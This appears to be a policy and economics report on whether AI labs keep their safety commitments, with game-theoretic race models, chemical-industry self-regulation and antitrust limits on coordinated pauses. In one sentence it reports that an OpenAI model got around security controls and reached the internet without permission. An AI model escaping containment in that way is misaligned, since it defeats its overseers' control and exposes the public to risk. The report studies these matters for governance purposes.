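OpenAI's safety promises faced a serious test in 2026. Its 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was, making Astra the first model the company had put at that level. The classification meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

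OpenAI accepted a designation that required stronger safeguards, though it could have avoided the trouble by deciding that the evidence was unclear, as evidence about thresholds often is. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter research security and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's early classifiers, and it is a serious expense if it applies to most of what a lab runs.

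But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, and Astra was on the market by the autumn. The rule required a halt only until OpenAI itself had specified adequate safeguards, so it may have improved the safeguards without delaying the product much.

The people doing this work may have had less support than before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

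Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). An incident like that gives a company good reason to pause training even without a safety promise, so it is hard to credit the delay to one.

### How well companies kept their White House promises

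The most systematic study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. It covers the fifteen companies that made commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

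The study is better evidence of whether outsiders can check the promises than of whether companies keep them, because the rubric rewards disclosure. A company that scored zero on weight security may have protected its weights and sensibly kept quiet about how, while a company could score well by publishing an impressive document and still do little. For most of the sixteen companies, outsiders couldn't check the promises on weight security.

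Few of the White House promises were expensive, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what a lab does when safety and sales conflict. OpenAI made a separate, more revealing promise that same month, July 2023, when it said it would devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Computing power used that way can't train or run products. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

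More recent assessments don't settle whether labs keep their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index graded companies' general safety practices but didn't check each old promise. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, such as publishing reports on time, not whether its models are safe enough.

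### What happened when chemical companies promised to be careful

The chemical industry tried something similar for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Members had to adopt the codes, but at first no outsider checked whether they followed them, and the association didn't punish those that didn't.

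King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made a difference. American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so the researchers could compare members' emissions with those of chemical companies that hadn't joined. They adjusted for plant size and type of chemical production because both affect emissions.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The whole industry was getting cleaner during these years, so members could truthfully report progress while falling behind non-members.

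The most likely explanation is free-riding. A company with a bad record gains a lot from sharing the industry's better reputation, and if nobody checks, it can do so without paying for cleaner equipment. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later used different methods and found an even worse result. They estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

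In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. That made it harder to sign up and do nothing, because a company could now fail an audit. But the auditors mainly checked whether companies had procedures for setting goals, training staff and correcting faults. A plant could have excellent procedures and still release more pollution than its neighbour. Emissions had also been falling for years, so a further fall after certification wouldn't by itself show that the audits had caused it.

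AI companies are now taking a similar step. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot is in addition to the auditors that the White House Accord requires. The organisations have rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing their findings. They go beyond checking procedures and look at whether the safeguards work.

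The labs may keep their promises somewhat better than the early members of Responsible Care did, because there are only a handful of them and journalists and rival researchers watch them closely. The association had well over a hundred members, and few people could have named one that was breaking its promises. But anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, and there is no comparable figure for how dangerous an AI model is.

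### Is a promise worth anything if the company can change it?

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite think it did harm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined the company, or argued for voluntary policies instead of regulation, because they believed Anthropic would stop if it had to, and they can't undo those decisions now. Mowshowitz expects the new version to have some influence on the company, but sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

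The critics also argue more generally that people make binding promises because they expect to be tempted later. If a company can withdraw a pledge whenever keeping it becomes expensive, the pledge restrains the company only when it has little reason to break it.

Defenders of the change reply that a pledge nobody could keep was already worth little and might have been dangerous, because a government that believes labs will stop by themselves has less reason to prepare its own rules. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises on paper that it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

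A rigid rule can also bias how a company interprets the tests that trigger it. If a bad result would stop the company's most important project, everyone involved has a reason to read an unclear result as a good one. Anthropic says that when it was unsure, it added the safeguards as a precaution. That might have been harder if it had meant going a year without a new model.

The defenders are persuasive about the highest safety levels. If the security a pledge requires doesn't exist, the pledge amounts to a promise to leave the industry, which Anthropic had never said it would do. Their case for why the company had to act when it did is weaker. The careless competitor was still hypothetical, and with a clause like OpenAI's, a lab can keep its obligation until such a competitor appears.

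The evidence is mixed. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) describes examples Amodei listed in October, including holding back Mythos and turning away companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Both accounts could be true. Most of the examples involve decisions the company made as situations arose, so they are better evidence about its leaders than about its written promises.

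### What a promise costs if the company can drop it

In the three-firm model, the incumbents' freedom to withdraw a promise limits their loss of market share. A promise that adds 4 to both incumbents' unit costs cuts each one's profit from 225 to 169. If one then drops the promise, its profit rises to 256, a gain of 87. The other would then gain 81 by dropping it too.

Dropping a promise also has a cost, because staff may leave and customers may lose trust. Suppose that cost is 50 for each incumbent. Both would then abandon the promise, and the entrant's share would fall back from 39.5% to 33.3%. They would keep a promise that added only 1 to their unit costs, because a firm would gain only 22 by breaking it. In this example, the incumbents drop any promise that adds more than about 2.3 to their unit costs, so the entrant's share can't stay above roughly 37%.

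A lab will therefore give up market share to keep a promise only until the loss hurts it more than breaking the promise would. This also limits how much safety the promise can provide, at least when the safeguards are expensive to run. A promise that a lab abandons under pressure loses it few customers, but protects the public only until then.

Amodei believes competition for recruits strongly influences AI companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company that goes back on its word could likewise find it harder to recruit. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, Nolan adds, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and the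 speakers included a former employee who had resigned over safety.

The protesters mainly objected to using AI to build more powerful AI, so the withdrawn pledge can't explain all of this. None of it is visible in the company's steep revenue growth or record share offering. If customers and investors punished the company at all, the effect was far too small to notice beside everything else that was going well.

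California's fines for breaking a published framework discourage broken promises less than they might, because a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also covers the legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in its voluntary policy wouldn't necessarily break the law. Lying about whether it had kept the promise could still be illegal.

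This makes it risky to infer from healthy sales that strict safety commitments lose labs little business. The commitments still in force in late 2026 are the ones whose effect on business labs were willing to accept. Nobody has market figures for a lab that kept a promise after it became ruinous, because the lab with the best-known promise of that kind rewrote it before that point.

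## How much do rivals gain when one lab slows down?

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause partly because it expected less careful developers to overtake it. Nobody knows how much business a lab would lose by pausing, because no leading lab has stopped for long while its rivals carried on. Economists have instead built models of AI races. In these models, a lab that pauses loses anywhere from almost none to nearly all of its chance of leading the market, depending on how long it waits and how its rivals respond.

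### A race with a single decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known early model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team decides how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. A team that fears disaster may still skimp on safety, because a very careful team will probably lose, and its caution then does nothing to reduce the risk.

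In this model, extra teams and enmity between teams can each increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe their model as a static game because each team decides only once. No team can therefore see a rival slow down and respond. The model also doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how much a team would lose by delaying three months.

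### The price of arriving late

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs from the point when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. One lab eventually wins a commercial prize, which Gan assumes is worth half of everything the labs have at stake.

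A lab's chance of winning depends on *T*, the month in which it reaches the end point:

Chance of winning = e^(−*kT*) / (the sum of e^(−*kT*) over all the labs)

The number *k* determines how much timing matters. If *k* is zero, the winner is random, and if it is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses a value of 0.075.

Only the differences between arrival times matter, so the labs that arrive on time can have *T* = 0. Each of them then contributes e^0, or 1, to the sum. A lab that arrives three months after two on-time rivals contributes e^(−0.225), or 0.799. Its chance is 0.799/2.799, or 28.5%, compared with 33.3% if all three had arrived together. A lab twelve months late contributes e^(−0.9), or 0.407, and its chance is 16.9%.

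The two rivals share the gain equally. After a three-month delay, each has a 35.7% chance. If one rival is an established lab and the other is an entrant, the entrant gains only half of what the slower lab loses.

These percentages are chances of leading, not market shares, so a fall from 33.3% to 28.5% doesn't mean that the late lab loses one customer in seven. It might still take the lead, or it might lose far more of its business than the percentages suggest.

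Nobody has measured *k* either. Gan started from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which labs at full speed finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He assumed that these labs would spend half of their computing power on research, then chose the value of *k* that would make them want to. This method fixes only *k* multiplied by the prize's share of the total stake, so other pairs of numbers fit the scenario equally well:

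| Prize's share of what is at stake | *k* | Chance if 1 month late | 3 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.15 | 30.1% | 24.2% | 7.6% |
| One half (Gan's assumption) | 0.075 | 31.7% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| Three quarters | 0.05 | 32.2% | 30.1% | 21.5% |

A year's delay could therefore lower a lab's chance by 12 to 26 percentage points, even if the rest of the scenario is right. A short delay has a fairly small effect in every row. If Anthropic's six-week training delay made it arrive six weeks after two level rivals, its chance would fall to about 31% with Gan's value of *k*.

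### Why a racing lab won't wait as long as the industry would

Every lab in Gan's model wants to avoid a catastrophe, which would destroy its business along with everyone else's. The labs race anyway, and a small example with Gan's numbers shows why.

Suppose each lab's business is worth 100 and the prize is worth 300. A lab with a one-in-three chance of the prize has 200 at stake. If all three labs wait a month, nobody's chances change. Each loses only about 0.5, because Gan assumes that money is worth 0.25% less if it arrives a month later. Waiting together is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25%. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.)

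A lab that waits alone also loses the 0.5, and it loses another 5 because its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The total is 5.5, or 2.75% of its stake. Because its two rivals keep going, its wait removes only a third of the danger that a joint wait would. So it will wait another month only if a joint wait would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the reduction the labs would require if they decided together.

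Racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Few companies or governments would accept such slow research for nearly six years. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most twelve months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

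### One lab's restraint

Gan also calculates what happens when one lab slows down and the other two respond as they like. The last column below uses the model's formulas for arrival times and the prize to calculate the result for the lab that slows down.

| Research by the restrained lab | Research by each rival | Chance of catastrophe | Share of a common rule's benefit | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
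|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | – | 1 in 3 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 30% | About 1 in 5 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 28% | About 1 in 7 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 27% | About 1 in 80 |

A lab that slows all the way to the coordinated pace nearly gives up its chance of leading, which few shareholders would tolerate. Its rivals respond by cutting research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls 27% as much as it would if all three labs slowed to the coordinated pace.

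Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. With Gan's numbers, they don't respond to a very small slowdown. If the prize were smaller relative to the labs' existing businesses, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

The model leaves out what the restrained lab earns from customers in the meantime. A lab that cuts research from 50% to 10% of its computing power has 85% left for customers instead of 45%, so it could serve more people or lower its prices. Its market share might rise for a while, then fall when rivals release better models. Strong sales this year could therefore come from a lab that has lost most of its chance of leading in a few years.

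### How much depends on the scenario?

A 75% chance of catastrophe is a very pessimistic starting point. When Gan starts from 25%, a racing lab requires a reduction in danger about seven times as large as the industry would, rather than 33 times.

If the risk from a rapid takeoff at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *k* fits the assumption that labs spend half of their computing power on research, because they would spend more than half even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. The model's figure should be higher, since those surveys didn't ask about a rapid takeoff at full speed, but someone who accepts the survey estimates can't use Gan's *k* to work out what a lab loses by delaying.

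The labs in Gan's model also choose one level of research and keep it throughout, so they can't stop for three months and then catch up, or wait to see what a rival does.

In the model, promises about safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe less than promises about speed do. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it requires audits but lets each lab choose its own pace.

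### More competitors, or no secrets

An extra competitor makes each lab less willing to wait, because a lab that moves faster can take the prize from one more company. With two labs, each uses 11% of its computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, those figures rise to 50% and 75%. With four, each lab uses the maximum, 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

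These results assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given level of research. If each new lab instead brings its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated as the number of labs grows from one to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when there are more firms. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving general AI to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it might as well try to win.

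If these models are right, uncommitted entrants can make incumbents less careful before they take any customers. The models also suggest that fewer competitors would be safer, which would suit the incumbents. They barely cover the usual harms of weak competition, such as high prices, and Gan's model doesn't include prices.

Complete openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability research immediately, each lab's work would advance all of them equally, and none could get ahead. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

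Today's open-weight developers are far from this ideal. A developer that waits months to publish a trained model gets a head start, and the weights don't fully reveal how it made the model. Gan's result also holds only if labs do no important research in private, and it leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that releasing weights would slow the race.

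### Models in which rivals wait too

A lab seems to lose less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to doing so, which makes the race safer and may leave every company better off. In Gan's analysis, rivals respond much less reliably, so economists don't agree even on the direction of the effect.

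A company that can rewrite its policy at a board meeting may not convince its competitors that it will stay slow. The first lab to relax its promise would also make the next promise harder to believe.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other by changing speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader advances until it is a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower keeps going until it draws level. When the two are level and not too far ahead of safety knowledge, both wait.

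A lab that pauses in this way loses only its lead. Its rival has no reason to rush past it, because that would risk the rival's own profits. Similarly, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only while it is clearly ahead.

When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing by both firms is stable and racing by both is not. In between, either can happen, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety and patience about profits both favour pacing.

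Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a long lead before its competitor notices. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information could increase the danger, but the teams in their model made a single decision and could not respond to what they learned. Labs that compete for years can use the same information to check that others are still waiting.

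A company can also gain by letting a rival release first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Releasing early wins a larger market share, because user data improves the product and customers find it hard to switch. But the system may turn out to be unsafe, and a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience.

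Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching second costs a lab $2 billion if the technology is safe, while launching an unsafe model costs it $20 billion. If both labs' models would have the same flaw and the first launch would reveal it, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a flaw exceeds about 9%.

Choi and colleagues find that firms race when the first-mover advantage is large and the risk is fairly low. At somewhat higher risk, they may move too slowly, each hoping a rival will try the technology first. So a lab that delays a release for testing doesn't necessarily give its rivals an advantage, and it might avoid an expensive mistake that they make. This argument is weaker if the lab delays training, because a lab that hasn't built the model can't quickly launch it once a rival has shown that the technology is safe.

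### Limits that apply to everyone

Lab leaders increasingly say they want common limits. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government in July to help build tools for pacing AI. Amodei called for slower development in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the idea. Also in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

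Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

Like Gan, they argue for a common rule because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's share of firms on Ramp held steady the next month, though any lost sales would probably come later.

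Altman and Brockman's proposal left out details a working agreement would need: where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, and what would happen to a lab that didn't.

They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's explanation that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

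Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) was keen to work on shared measures but doubted that perplexity would be enough. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. He argued that labs could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

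Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities improved about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the closed labs are similar, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take at most 23 months. His range for that maximum is 16 to 34 months. Progress could easily take less time, because labs would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

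The form of a limit also affects who gains from it. A limit on how capable a model may be stops the leaders first. If open-weight developers are about three months behind, they could catch up about three months after the leaders stopped. A limit on how much research a lab may do, like the one in Gan's model, slows everyone and leaves the leaders ahead. Incumbents that accepted the capability limit Altman and Brockman proposed would risk their lead, so it is hard to dismiss the proposal as a way to keep entrants out.

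The safeguards test could restore some of that lead. A lab that had invested heavily in safety would be ready to pass the limit before its competitors, so its safety work would help it sell better models sooner. A small entrant might be stuck at the limit because it lacked evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of pacing already worry that government involvement would mainly protect incumbents. Bueno de Mesquita's more generous explanation for companies' calls for regulation is that common rules relieve the pressure on them to cut corners. An outsider would struggle to tell these motives apart, and a company could have both.

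### Would an agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If labs agreed to stop developing certain models, a court might see this as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the things the law was written to prevent.

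The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. It makes courts weigh the research's benefits and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. In December 2024, federal regulators also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies have less idea of what is allowed.

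Antitrust risk can discourage labs from cooperating on safety even if they would win in court. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Anthropic had asked regulators which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Gan mentions that even the Accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement, so this part of the law doesn't stop it. The law is therefore strictest about coordinated restraint, which would set each lab back the least. Pachocki's version may partly avoid the problem because, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would individually adopt a common limit. A court could still ask whether the labs had secretly coordinated, especially if their executives met often and announced identical limits the same week.

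In Gan's model, labs that did almost no research would have nearly 95% of their computing power available for customers, compared with 45% when racing. One possible defence of a pause is therefore that it could increase the supply of current AI, even though it would delay future AI. It is unclear whether customers would be better off overall, and they would certainly lose if the labs also agreed on prices.

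Felstead suggests that Congress amend the cooperative research law to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with a transparent process for reviewing them. Labs could get an answer sooner by asking the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before signing it. If Congress set a limit itself, that would remove most of the difficulty, because labs would be following a law and wouldn't need an agreement.

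### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American labs would leave out many of the entrants most likely to benefit from it. OpenAI expects that models from around the world, including open ones, "will increasingly approach today's frontier".

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of what an outsider could gain. Suppose two leading labs are level and a third is three months behind, with a 28.5% chance of the prize. If the two leaders agree to wait three months, the outsider draws level and its chance rises to 33.3%. If they wait a year, the outsider ends up nine months ahead and becomes the favourite, with a chance of about 50%, or between 44% and 66% using the other values of *k* in the earlier table.

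This may overestimate the outsider by assuming it can keep up its speed without the leaders' advances. Developers that train their models on the answers of a leading lab's models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Chinese developers would still have trouble getting enough advanced chips. But an outsider with plenty of chips and its own research could keep progressing at about the same speed.

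A member of the agreement could also cheat. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly speeds up while the others obey the rule improves its odds in the same way an outsider does. The others would need to find out before it had built a lead they couldn't close. Published perplexity scores might help, but only if someone other than the lab could check them, including those for unreleased models.
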